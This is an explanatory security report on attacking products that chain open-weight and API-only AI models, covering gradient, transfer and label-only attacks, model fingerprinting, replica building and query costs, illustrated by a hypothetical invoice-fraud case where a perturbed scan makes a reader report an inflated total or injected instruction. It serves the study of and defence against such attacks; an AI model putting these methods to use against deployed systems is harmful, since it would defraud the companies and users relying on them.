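# Attacking systems that combine open-weight and API-only AI models: what attackers can know, query and achieve

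## What is a mixed system of open and closed models, and how is it attacked?

Many products that look like one AI assistant contain several models. One may turn a photograph or a recording into text, another may search a store of documents, and a large language model then writes the answer. Some of these are *open-weight models*, whose parameters (the numbers that training fixes) anyone can download, and the developer runs them on its own machines. Others are *API-only models*, which stay on their owner's servers and which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. The developer pays to send them inputs and receive outputs through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one program calls another. A *mixed system* is a product whose output depends on at least one model of each kind, and a *component* is any single model or processing step inside it.

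An outsider can download an open-weight component, run it as often as they like, and compute exactly how its output responds to tiny changes in its input, all without the product's owner seeing. With an API-only component, they can only send inputs and receive outputs, and the owner charges for each exchange and can log it. Security researchers want to know how much having a copy of one component helps an outsider attack the whole system.

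The simplest case is a chain of two components:

$$y = h_2(h_1(x))$$

Here x is the input, h1 is the first component, h2 is the second, and y is the output the user receives. *Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) uses this notation for systems in which an attacker can copy only the last model. Collado and Stangl expect their results to extend to mixtures of open and closed models, but they did not test one.

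In a hypothetical but ordinary invoice assistant, a supplier emails a scanned invoice, x, and an open-weight text reader, h1, turns the scan into text. The product adds a fixed instruction to that text and sends both to an API-only language model, h2, which returns y: the payee, the amount, the due date and a recommendation to pay or to hold. The language model receives only text, so if the reader outputs a total of 9,100 where the invoice shows 1,900, no later step has the correct figure. A more cautious design would also send the scan, so that y = h2(h1(x), x), and the language model could compare the text with the scan.

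### Where the open model sits

In the invoice assistant, the open model comes first and turns something visual into text. OmniParser V2 does the same for computer screens. According to Microsoft's *OmniParser V2*, a fine-tuned YOLOv8 detector finds the clickable regions of a screenshot, and a captioner based on Florence-2 describes what each region does. Microsoft Research packages the parser in OmniTool, a ready-made Windows environment that supports API-only models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open models. Adding the parser can greatly improve a model's ability to find items on a screen. Microsoft Research reports that on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding tiny targets on high-resolution screens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (a 2024 model, since replaced) scored 0.8 by itself and 39.6 with the parser. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024),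 which attacks web agents that combine an open captioner with a closed language model, notes that developers often run such input processors on the user's machine instead of a server, which is a practical reason to expect open weights in this position.

An open speech model can also run alongside a closed language model. Open WebUI is an open-source interface for chatting with models of the user's choice. According to its *Reduce RAM Usage* page, the software may load its own speech and document-search models even when the language model is an external one from OpenAI. The local speech recogniser is Whisper, which OpenAI released for download, and anyone can look up its default size, "base", in Open WebUI's *Environment Variables*.

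Document search in Open WebUI uses a different layout, in which the open model only selects text. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software fetches passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the language model's input. An *embedding model* converts the question and every stored passage into vectors (long lists of numbers), and the software picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration* lists all-MiniLM-L6, a small open model, as the default. Instructions from ICER (2025), the research-computing institute at Michigan State University, list the L6-v2 release as the preloaded default and explain how to swap in another model from the public Hugging Face library. If q is the question and D is the set of stored documents, the chain becomes y = h2(q, h1(q, D)). An attacker who wants to reach h2 this way must first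 get a passage selected.

A *router* chooses which of several models will answer each request. It can save money by sending easy requests to a cheap open model and hard ones to an expensive closed model. Open Source For You's *Enterprise AI Costs Crash 67%* relays the vendor AI.cc's description of its own "Tiered Intelligence Stack", which sends high-volume work to open models and keeps proprietary ones for advanced reasoning and coding. That description concerns the models behind the router, but an attacker would care more about the router itself, because public router weights would let anyone compute which inputs change its choice. The input reaches the chosen model unchanged, so an attack on the router changes only which model answers.

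The closed part can also come first. Collado and Stangl argue that in industrial pipelines an outsider may know nothing about the early processing, while an open model approximates the last step well. Their laboratory test system is the most similar published one to the invoice assistant. A segmentation model finds and crops the amount on a photographed cheque, and a publicly available Microsoft text recogniser reads it. Anyone can download both models, but the researchers treated the segmenter as closed and did not use its internals.

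Guard models, which screen a system's inputs or outputs for harmful content, are another way to mix open and closed models in one system. They exist in both open and closed versions, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

### How common mixing is

The best recent figures on mixed use come from SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, which reports a survey the analyst firm ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Of the 1,494 developers surveyed, all of whom were adding AI functions to their applications, half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

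SlashData's 50% is the share of developers who use both kinds of model, not the share of applications that are mixed systems. It includes developers who try an open model in one project and pay for a closed one in another. Of the 79% who use open models, 51% run them in production, which is about 40% of the whole sample. For closed models, the figure is 63% of 71%, or about 45%. So at most about 40% of these developers have both kinds in production, and the published percentages are also consistent with none of them doing so. The survey may also miss some mixed systems, because a developer who pays for an OpenAI model and runs a small default embedding model beside it might answer "closed only".

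Evidence at the level of companies is thinner. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey by the investment firm a16z in which more than a third of companies preferred proprietary models, a share that was growing. That preference presumably concerns the main language model and is little evidence about the readers and retrievers around it. Open Source For You reports AI.cc's figures that 64% of its enterprise accounts, by token volume, use its tiered arrangement, and that the average account used 4.7 models in early 2026, up from 2.1 a year earlier. AI.cc promotes this practice and the figures cover only its own customers, so they can't be generalized to all companies. Developers who work with both kinds of model are clearly common, but none of these sources gives the share of deployed products that chain the two together.

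### The basic attack

Attacks on the open part use the *gradient*, which developers also use to train neural networks. In training, the gradient measures how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Anyone with the parameters can run the same calculation on the input instead. For an image, this gives one number per pixel value, which measures how much the probability of a chosen output would rise or fall if that value increased slightly.

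The attacker picks a text z that the model ought to produce and looks for a *perturbation* δ, a small change to the image, that makes z as likely as possible. Wu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \log \pi(z \mid x + \delta)$$

where π is the model under attack and π(z | x + δ) the probability that it outputs z when it receives the altered image. The condition below "max" limits the largest change to any pixel value to ε. In words: maximise the log-probability of the attacker's target text, subject to a limit on the largest pixel change. The logarithm is there for convenience. A text reader writes its output piece by piece, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the pieces, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

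$$\log \pi(z \mid x+\delta) = \sum_t \log \pi(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x+\delta)$$

Projected gradient descent, a standard procedure, repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Wu and colleagues set this limit, ε, at 16/256 of the brightness range, so a white pixel can turn at most faintly grey. Such changes are very hard to see on a busy product photograph. They might show as a light speckle on the blank background of an invoice, though a clerk used to bad scans could easily ignore it.

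This method suits images, whose pixel values vary almost continuously, but not text, because characters are discrete and, as NIST notes, an altered text must also keep its meaning. Attacks on an embedding model that reads text therefore need some form of search over words, and they optimize the closeness between vectors instead of the probability of an output.

In the invoice assistant, the attacker can't compute gradients through both components, because the API returns none and the reader outputs text, which does not vary smoothly with the pixels. The attacker therefore chooses an intermediate target, such as the invoice's own text with the total changed to 9,100, and optimises the scan until the reader outputs it. For the attack to work, the reader has to produce that text inside the real product, and the language model has to act on it. If the first happens with probability p, and the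 second with probability q given the first, this route succeeds with probability pq. Optimising the scan raises p but not q, which depends on the attacker's guess about how the language model treats the text it receives, or on trials with that model through the API.

The guess is often easy. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The invoice assistant has this flaw because its language model receives the standing instruction and the supplier's text as a single input. Altered text can contain a false figure or a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

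An attack is *targeted* when the attacker chooses the wrong output, such as making the assistant read 1,900 as 9,100, and *untargeted* when any wrong output will do. Untargeted attacks are usually much easier because many more outputs count as success. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, so it means little unless the reader knows that goal. A targeted attack that succeeds 30% of the time can be stronger than an untargeted one that succeeds 80% of the time.

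### Attacking through a different model

In a *transfer attack*, an attacker who lacks a model's parameters computes gradients on another model, the *surrogate*, and hopes that the result carries over to the target. NIST describes two ways of getting a surrogate. Some attackers query the target and train a surrogate on its answers. Others never query the target and use a group of independently trained models, reasoning that an input that misleads all of them has a fair chance of misleading one more. When every component of their agents was closed, Wu and colleagues used the second method, with four public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, as surrogates.

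Researchers only partly understand why attacks developed on one model work on another. NIST cites several papers in which different models learned overlapping decision boundaries, the lines where a model's answer changes. It also cites Demontis and colleagues, who identified two factors, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. In its discussion of text triggers, NIST concludes that attackers can use the weights of open models to develop attacks on closed systems.

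That warning also applies to purely closed targets. In a mixed system, though, an attacker who downloads the same text reader that the invoice assistant runs has a copy of h1 itself rather than a surrogate, so the attack on h1 doesn't depend on transfer between models. The attack may still fail if the product's handling of the file (resizing, compression, cropping) destroys the perturbation, or if h2 doesn't act on the altered text. An attacker who has only a related model from the same family, or an older version, must again rely on transfer.

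### Access, and who the attacker is

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and works through its ordinary interface. *Grey-box* attacks fall between these two. For example, the attacker may know a model's architecture but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data.

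These categories describe an attacker's knowledge of a single model, but in a mixed system that knowledge differs between components. Collado and Stangl use "grey-box" in a way that covers this, since their grey-box attacker can have white-box access to one part of a system and black-box access to another. This sense fits the invoice assistant well and is the one that matters for mixed systems. "White-box" then means access to a model's parameters, which is looser than NIST's definition because a company can publish a model's weights and keep the training data private. The term "grey-box" may therefore refer to quite different assumptions in different papers.

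An attacker's access also depends on their relation to the product. NIST distinguishes attacks by the system's primary user, who has *query access*, from attacks by a third party with *resource control*, the power to change documents, web pages or other material that the system will take in. A dishonest clerk who operates the invoice assistant is a user, and can submit a scan, see the result, adjust the scan and submit it again. Each *end-to-end query* returns only the final output y, but the clerk can tell from it whether the last change helped.

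A dishonest supplier is a third party who controls only one file, not the standing instruction, the other invoices or when someone runs the assistant. Wu and colleagues gave their attacker a similar position, as a seller who can edit only their own listing, whose picture fills less than 5% of what the agent sees on the page. The supplier may learn the outcome weeks later, when the payment arrives or fails to arrive. The victim also differs, since a third party's attack often harms the user, as NIST points out. Here the user is the company that pays the inflated invoice.

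With so little feedback, the supplier has to do nearly all the work offline, which is possible because the text reader is open. If the supplier can also buy access to the same language model, they can combine the two into a *replica*, a private rebuild of the product on which failed attempts cost little and alert nobody at the company. How closely the replica matches the product depends on how well the supplier knows which reader and language model the product uses.

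## What can an attacker find out about the models inside?

Before the supplier in the invoice example can build a useful replica, they have to work out which models the company runs. Some of this information is public. They have to infer the rest from how the product behaves, which security researchers call *fingerprinting*. This usually means sending inputs that different models would respond to differently.

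Customers can also use fingerprinting to check that a provider serves the model it advertises. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) presents fingerprinting as a way for model owners to find out whether another service runs a copy of their model.

### What is public

Attackers can learn the most from open frameworks. Open WebUI's documentation lists its default embedding model and speech recogniser, and anyone can install the software and read the rest of its configuration. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif deployed version 0.9.6 in *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026). By default, it splits documents into 1,000-character chunks that overlap by 100 characters, uses a language model to turn the user's message into search queries, and passes the best three chunks to the model that answers. It also suggests a particular open *reranker*, a second model that re-sorts the chunks after the search. So an attacker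 who learns only that a company uses Open WebUI can guess most of the chain, although an administrator may have changed any part of it.

An attacker can also read software that runs on the user's own machine. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in 2025, demonstrates an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The attack used the default configuration for connecting Zapier, an automation service. That default turns on a "trust" setting in a local file, which lets the assistant run Zapier's tools without asking the user. An attacker who reads this setting learns that the model's output can trigger an action before any person has looked at it, but learns nothing about the model itself.

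*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) reports that some services name their language model so that customers can judge quality and price, while others withhold the name, partly to stay free to switch models and partly to avoid attacks designed for one model. A published name may also be incomplete. The coding assistant CodeGeeX shares its name with a family of open models that has at least four versions, and *TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack on coding assistants also known as ShadowCode, notes that the application does not disclose which version it runs. Public information therefore gives the attacker candidates to test. Researchers who studied Gmail did check that the production service used the published model.

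### Testing for a known image encoder

Many image products start with a pre-trained *encoder*, a model that converts a picture into a vector. The developer downloads the encoder, or rents it through an API, and trains a smaller model on top of it. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how an outsider can test which encoder a finished service contains.

The attacker lists some candidate encoders and picks an ordinary reference photograph r. For each candidate f, they start from an image x of random noise and adjust its pixels until the candidate gives the noise nearly the same vector as the photograph:

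$$\min_{x} \; \| f(x) - f(r) \|^2$$

The attacker adjusts a noise image to make the squared distance between its vector and the photograph's vector, both computed by the encoder f, as small as possible. The noise still looks nothing like the photograph, and a different encoder will usually give the two images quite different vectors. The attacker then sends both images to the service. If the service treats the noise like the photograph, it probably contains f.

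Fu and colleagues tried this with six public encoders, three from Hugging Face, two from Microsoft and one from OpenAI. They built 18 services by keeping each encoder fixed and training a small classifier on top of it for each of three sets of labelled images: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of everyday object and animal), SVHN (digits from house numbers) and Food-101 (101 dishes). The attack used ten reference photographs and, for each candidate encoder, five noise images per photograph. A candidate's score was the share of its 50 noise images that the service labelled the same as the matching photograph. The attack identified the correct encoder in 16 services and gave no answer for the other two, both of which used SVHN.

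The number of queries is large, but few of them reach the target. Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't compute gradients even for the candidates and has to estimate them. Each estimate tries 100 random directions and queries the candidate on both sides of the current image, which makes 200 queries, and each noise image takes 100 such steps:

$$10 \times 5 \times 100 \times 200 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

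At the prices they found for commercial encoders, at most $0.0001 per image, a million queries cost about $100 per candidate. All of these queries go to the candidate encoder. The target service receives only the ten photographs and 50 finished noise images per candidate, a total of 310 queries for all six candidates. If a candidate's weights are public, the attacker can compute the gradients on their own hardware and doesn't need the million API calls.

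Some of the 16 identifications rest on very little evidence, because of how the method decides that a score stands out. It converts each candidate's score s into a z-score, the distance from the average score measured in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{s - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

It names a candidate if that candidate alone has a z-score above 1.7. Suppose one of six candidates scores a and the other five score zero. The mean is then a/6 and the standard deviation is a/√6, so

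$$z = \frac{a - a/6}{a/\sqrt{6}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 2.04$$

The a cancels out, and the result is the highest z-score that any of six candidates can have, so the method gives the same maximum score for one match out of 50 as for 18. The correct encoder had 18 matches on the CIFAR-10 service built on Hugging Face's MobileNetV3 and one on the Food-101 service built on OpenAI's CLIP. The other encoders had no matches on either service.

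When Fu and colleagues removed the true encoder from the candidates in their test on the six CIFAR-10 services, the attack named a wrong encoder in one case. This contradicts their introduction, which says that the attack "never makes false-positive predictions", even when the true encoder is missing. The published scores show that this error also came from a single image that matched by chance. One of the five remaining candidates had one match in 50 and the rest had none, which gives z = 4/√5 ≈ 1.79.

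Removing a candidate doesn't change the others' scores, so anyone can use the published numbers to repeat this check on the other 12 services. Repeating it gives one more wrong answer, on Food-101, for a total of two in 18. An attacker who also required at least five matches in 50 would avoid both errors but lose three of the 16 correct identifications. That rule is chosen with hindsight, but identifying 13 of 18 services is still a good result for an attack that needs so few queries to the target.

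The same study also tests LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that joins a CLIP vision encoder to a language model. It answers in words rather than class labels, so Fu and colleagues asked it to rate the similarity of each noise image and photograph from 0 to 1. Among seven candidate encoders, the correct one had an average rating of 0.73 and the runner-up 0.66, and only the correct one passed the threshold. When they removed it from the list, the method identified no encoder. The margin is small and this is only one target, but the result suggests that an attacker can identify an encoder even through a language model's answers.

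Identifying the encoder helps an attacker in later attacks. Fu and colleagues trained copies of a CIFAR-10 service on the scores it returned. The copy with the right encoder agreed with the original on 98% of test images, compared with 74% for the copy with a wrong one. They also used LLaVA's encoder to make harmless-looking mosaics that led LLaVA to output false medical information. As a defence, they tried compressing incoming images as JPEGs. This stopped the encoder from being identified on both services they tested, but identification worked again when they enlarged the noise images from 64 to 512 pixels a side before sending them.

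Each of these target services contained one unmodified encoder. The invoice assistant would be a harder case, because a noise image could affect the output only through the reader's text, which a second model would then process. A reader that transcribed noise as a recognisable invoice would be very easy to identify, but Fu and colleagues did not test a chain of two models like this.

### Finding the embedding model behind document search

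Garra and colleagues apply a similar idea to text, testing 53 of the embedding models that select documents. These models learn from overlapping data and often retrieve the same passages, which might make them hard to tell apart. The simulated attacker could use 19 of the models and had to answer "unknown" for the other 34.

If the system shows the passages it retrieved, the attacker can use ordinary questions instead of specially optimised inputs. They send 20 questions, collect the passages returned, and have each candidate model rank those passages for the same questions. The candidate whose rankings match the system's results is probably the one in use. When the system hides the order of its results, questions on a single topic work better than random ones, because many passages are plausible matches for each question and small differences between models determine which ones are returned.

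If the system shows only a generated answer, the attacker adds a nonsense-looking string of 30 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to a question. In the main experiment, the question was about George Washington and also asked the language model to describe the text it had received. The researchers optimised strings for each candidate embedding model to move the question's vector towards passages about Harry Potter. An answer about Harry Potter suggests that the system uses the model the string was optimised for.

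An ordinary optimiser picks words related to Harry Potter, which work on nearly every embedding model. To single out one model, Garra and colleagues stopped the optimiser from using words from the target passages and many words close to them in meaning, so it had to exploit that model's peculiarities. On average, 90.4 of the first 100 passages were about Harry Potter on the intended model, compared with 3.8 on the other models.

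| What the attacker sees | Optimised or ordinary queries sent | Correct verdicts on 53 embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| At least the top two passages, in order | 20 | 100% |
| Three passages, order hidden | 400 | 94.3% |
| Only the generated answer, simple test system | 190 | 92.5% |
| Only the generated answer, Open WebUI | 190 | 83.0% |

These percentages count "unknown" as correct for the 34 models outside the attacker's list, so an attacker who always answered "unknown" would be right 64% of the time. In Open WebUI, the method identified 16 of the 19 listed models and correctly answered "unknown" for 28 of the 34 others, wrongly naming a listed model for the remaining six. It was therefore right 83% of the time.

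The Open WebUI experiment matters most here because it tested real mixed systems. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, which is available only through OpenAI's API, and most of the embedding models were open. The experiment used the software's own chunking and query rewriting, along with its suggested reranker. Query rewriting reduced the attack's success most, even though the attacker first sent a message asking the system to leave the next query unchanged. It lowered the share of strings that filled all three top places with the target topic on the intended model from 96% to 84%. Reranking made little difference.

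The attacker still needs to know a topic that occurs in the documents. Garra and colleagues also used a collection with only two subjects, a Harry Potter novel and textbooks on algorithms. They suspect that this caused some of the wrong identifications, because any string that moved a question away from algorithms could only move it toward Harry Potter. A company archive covers more subjects, so that error may be less common there. The method suits someone who can query the system, such as a dishonest employee. An outsider who can only plant a document would have to guess the embedding model, and the obvious guess is the framework's default.

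### Recognising the steps between models

Attackers can sometimes infer processing steps that don't involve a model. AI products often shrink large images before a model receives them, and a shrunken image can show content that was invisible at full size. To exploit this, Trail of Bits needed to know how each product shrinks its images. The three common methods compute each new pixel from one, four or sixteen old ones, and software libraries implement the same method slightly differently.

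The researchers made test images of checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges. Shrinking such patterns leaves flaws, such as blur, false ripples or shifts in colour, that depend on the shrinking method and the software library. Trail of Bits reports that these tests typically gave enough information to identify both, but it publishes no success rate. The firm then carried out working attacks on several Google products and on Genspark, an AI assistant from another company, which would have been difficult if it had usually misidentified the shrinking step.

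An attacker who knows the resizing step can include it in the replica and check that a perturbation survives it.

### Naming the language model

Asking a language model for its name is easy but unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 open models that gave a wrong answer. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B gave an answer that linked it to DeepMind.

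LLMmap instead sends a fixed set of questions and uses a trained classifier to compare the answers with those of known models. A good question produces very different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model when its instructions or random settings change. Questions about a model's training can work even if the model makes up its answer, because different models tend to make up different answers. Pasquini and colleagues used eight questions to identify 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. These included open and closed models, some of them closely related, such as two variants of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can accept.

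That result held up poorly in a later, more realistic test. Li and colleagues ran 12 models with 18 *system prompts* (the standing instructions a developer adds to every request), many of them long and taken from public projects for tasks like medical advice or database work. They compared each model with 27 candidates. LLMmap's first choice was correct 36.6% of the time when its reference answers came from one general prompt. Its accuracy rose to 57.4% when the reference answers covered the other prompts and there were only 12 candidates.

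Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so they had no reason to make LLMmap perform as well as it could. But their explanation for the drop is plausible. A long system prompt can influence an answer more than the short question does, in which case answers collected under a different system prompt are a poor reference.

The AdaptPrint method uses the service's own answers as the reference. It first asks the service and every candidate model a question that suits the service, such as a shopping question for a shopping assistant. It then gives the candidates the first part of the service's answer to continue, and finally asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question. AdaptPrint picks the candidate whose texts are most similar to the service's in meaning and wording. Giving the candidates a long extract from the service's answer reduces the effect of the hidden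 prompt. With three starting questions, AdaptPrint's first choice was correct 80.6% of the time among 27 candidates and 87.0% among 12. With only one starting question and 27 candidates, accuracy was between 56% and 66%.

AdaptPrint's questions are also less conspicuous than LLMmap's. Filters for off-topic questions rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts and 3 of AdaptPrint's 54. A tool that detects attempts to make a model break its rules flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions and none of AdaptPrint's.

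The 27 candidates included no model from Anthropic, and the closed models from OpenAI and Google were small or old, so these figures may not apply to the largest current models. But a short list of likely models is often enough for an attacker. The correct model was among AdaptPrint's top three guesses 90.3% of the time, and building three replicas is not much harder than building one.

All of this assumes the attacker can ask questions. *Invisible Traces* (2025) combines LLMmap's questions with a classifier that works on ordinary responses, for applications where access to the model is restricted or indirect. The invoice supplier might be able to use the classifier alone if the assistant also writes the company's emails to suppliers.

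Pasquini and colleagues point out that correctly identifying a model helps an attacker even if the model is closed, because the attacker can then develop the attack on the provider's own API instead of on the product.

### What API outputs have revealed

An API that returns numbers along with text can reveal facts about a closed model's internal structure. A language model ends by multiplying an internal vector h, with perhaps a few thousand entries, by a fixed matrix W. The result is a list of scores called *logits*, one for every token in the vocabulary:

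$$\text{logits} = W h$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but if h has d entries, every list of logits is a linear combination of the same d columns of W. An attacker who collects more than d complete lists can therefore find d by counting how many are linearly independent. The lists span the same space as the columns of W, so they also reveal a good deal about W.

Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried out such an attack on OpenAI's API. For less than $20 they recovered the final matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates, and found that the models' internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

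Logits can also identify a model. Pasquini and colleagues describe a method by Yang and Wu that sends 300 random queries and compares the spaces the logits span. They object that applications usually return only text, as do most mixed systems. Even where an attacker can get logits, the final matrix is a small part of a large model and provides no gradient through the rest, so the API-only component remains a black box.

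### What usually stays hidden

Fingerprinting finds the closest model on a list, which is often less than an attacker wants. In several experiments, Garra and colleagues' method misidentified the embedding model nomic-v1 as its successor, nomic-v1.5. In Yang and colleagues' definition of a grey-box attack, the attacker can infer which open model an application uses, but not its version, its size or any fine-tuning (further training by the developer). In their test of CodeGeeX, they developed the attack on one public version without knowing whether the application ran the same one, and it still succeeded in most attempts.

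Fine-tuning is harder to detect from these results than a model's version. Fu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed in all 18 of their image services, and LLaVA uses CLIP's original encoder, so neither case involves a fine-tuned encoder. If the company in the invoice example has trained its text reader further on its own paperwork, the supplier may identify the right model family but still have only a related model, not h1 itself. The attack would then again depend on transfer from that model to h1.

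The system prompt generally stays hidden too. LLMmap and AdaptPrint are designed to recognise a model despite its prompt, but neither recovers the prompt's text. This is a serious gap for the supplier because the prompt affects how the language model handles a suspicious total or an odd sentence. A replica with the right two models but the wrong prompt can therefore give a poor estimate of whether the attack will work.

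Connecting code is the hardest part for an attacker to list, because the attacker may not know that a step exists. Trail of Bits could test for image shrinking because it knew that products commonly shrink images. The supplier's replica would lack the few lines of ordinary code that compare each invoice total with the original purchase order, and the supplier might learn about them only when the payment failed to arrive.

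## What can an attacker query, and at what cost?

The clerk who operates the invoice assistant could discover a hidden purchase-order check within days, because the assistant would keep holding invoices whose totals differed from the order. The supplier can't test for the check this way. The attacks each of them can attempt depend on what they can send to the system and what they get back.

### What a query returns

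The most useful reply contains *confidence scores*, the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. If a small change to an image raises the score of the attacker's target answer from 0.02 to 0.03, the attacker knows the change helped. With enough such comparisons, they can estimate the gradient without the model's parameters. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that commercial vision services often return scores for their top few answers, but most finished products return only text.

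A bare label gives the attacker much less, since it shows only which side of a decision boundary the input is on. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only this label. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only steps that leave the answer wrong. The clerk could start from a scan that openly shows 9,100 and blend it towards the real invoice as long as the assistant still reports 9,100.

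Later attacks choose their steps better. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker tries n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each with a small step of size s. The value φ is +1 if the step leads to a wrong answer and −1 if it leads to the right one. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the resulting estimate of the gradient's direction, here with s for the step size:

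$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(x + s\,u_i)\,u_i$$

The attacker adds the directions that lead to wrong answers and subtracts the others, so the average points into the region of wrong answers. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, and that later methods cut this number by a factor of ten to a thousand.

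When a product returns text, the attacker has to turn it into a label, for example by checking whether the reply contains "9,100". The label is noisy because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A third party may see only an action, such as a payment. If the payment doesn't arrive, the supplier can't tell which part of the attack failed.

### Five forms of access

An attacker who can query only the whole system, like the clerk, gets the final output and can run a label-only attack on the entire chain. When an attempt fails, the attacker can't tell where it failed. The reader may have ignored the perturbation, or it may have produced the wrong total, which the language model then rejected. Collado and Stangl tried this kind of attack on their cheque reader, and it failed.

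Access to each component separately removes that ambiguity, and it can save a great many queries. Suppose that one perturbed scan in 100 makes the reader output a given false text (p = 0.01) and that one false text in 50 persuades the language model (q = 0.02). An attacker who tries random combinations on the whole system needs on average

$$\frac{1}{pq} = 5{,}000$$

attempts. Separate access lets them first find a persuasive text and then a scan that produces it, which takes 1/q + 1/p = 150 attempts on average. Real attacks don't search at random, but the saving has the same cause: the attacker can keep a success against one component while working on the other.

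Some products show intermediate outputs, such as text extracted for a clerk to check or passages returned by a search. These outputs are as useful as separate access for locating failures, and they come from the victim's own system, with its real prompt and processing steps. Garra and colleagues also needed far fewer queries to identify embedding models when they could see the returned passages.

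Anyone who can open an account with the provider can also query the API-only model directly. They get the text it produces without the product's standing instruction, which is enough to test how it responds to a false total or an odd sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one version of the model, so an attacker's account and a victim's product would use the same one. Some models are harder to access. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations and, through a security product, to its enterprise customers.

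An attacker with no access to the victim's instance has to submit a finished input and wait, so they cannot run a label-only search. They can still run white-box attacks on a component they have downloaded, use transfer attacks from a surrogate, and guess about the rest of the system. The supplier is in this position but can also rent the language model and combine it with the downloaded component to build a replica of the system.

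### What a replica offers and what it lacks

The case for replicas rests on how these systems work and still needs experimental support. If an outsider can download the reader and rent the language model, they can connect the two on their own machine and get better access than the clerk has to the real product. They can compute gradients for the reader and see the text that passes between the components. An attack that succeeds on the replica must then also work on the product, and every difference between the two makes that less certain.

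The system prompt affects only the second half of the attack. The reader turns the scan into the same text whatever instruction the language model receives, so a wrong guess about the prompt changes q and leaves p alone. If the attacker makes n trials with the replica, the standard error of the measured success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 100 trials and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. More trials reduce this error, but not the error from testing with the wrong prompt. A careful attacker would therefore write perhaps 20 plausible prompts, test each one 50 times, which takes 1,000 calls, and then choose a false text that works under most of them.

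Fine-tuning mainly affects the open-weight model, where it lowers p by an amount the attacker can't measure offline. The API-only model may not be fine-tuned at all. For example, OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so a product that uses it runs the same model as everyone else. The attacker would still have to guess the product's reasoning effort setting, but could test all five levels.

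Private data is the one thing an attacker can't add to the replica by spending more money. An attacker who plants a passage in a company's document store can compute how close the passage is to a likely question, but not whether three other documents are closer. The supplier can't look up the company's purchase orders either, and an automatic check against them would stop an altered total however well the attack works on the two models.

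### The processing step in front of the model

Connecting code also includes simple operations, such as resizing, cropping and compressing images. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much an attacker loses by ignoring them. They attacked a public image classifier, ResNet-18, using only the labels it returned, first by itself and then behind an ordinary processing step. In their main example, a standard attack found perturbations averaging 3.7 in size against the classifier alone and 28.5, over seven times as large, when the system processed the image first. Smaller perturbations mean a stronger attack.

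The resizing experiments show why. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by the simplest method keeps only about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels survive spreads the changes over all of them. If the changes are equally large everywhere, the sum of their squares is 21 times larger than necessary, and the distance, which is the square root of that sum, is about 4.6 times larger. In the experiments, a targeted version of HopSkipJump, a standard label-only attack, needed a perturbation of 153.4 when it ignored the resizing and 33.3 when it accounted for it, which is also a ratio of 4.6. Without any resizing, it needed 32.2.

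Extra queries didn't make up for this ignorance, so its effect can't be expressed as a number of additional queries. In tests with another targeted attack, the perturbations stopped shrinking after around 10,000 queries, and they stayed larger in the versions that ignored the processing than in those that accounted for it.

Learning the step is cheap by comparison. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two images that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. They then guess a processing step and construct altered versions of the two images that this step would turn into exactly the same model inputs. If the guess is right, neither label changes. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably flip, because the original pair sat so close to the boundary. The researchers tried this on public models hosted by Hugging Face, with ten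 models per experiment:

| What the attacker has to find out | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a short list of typical settings | 49 |
| Centre crop of any size | 52 |
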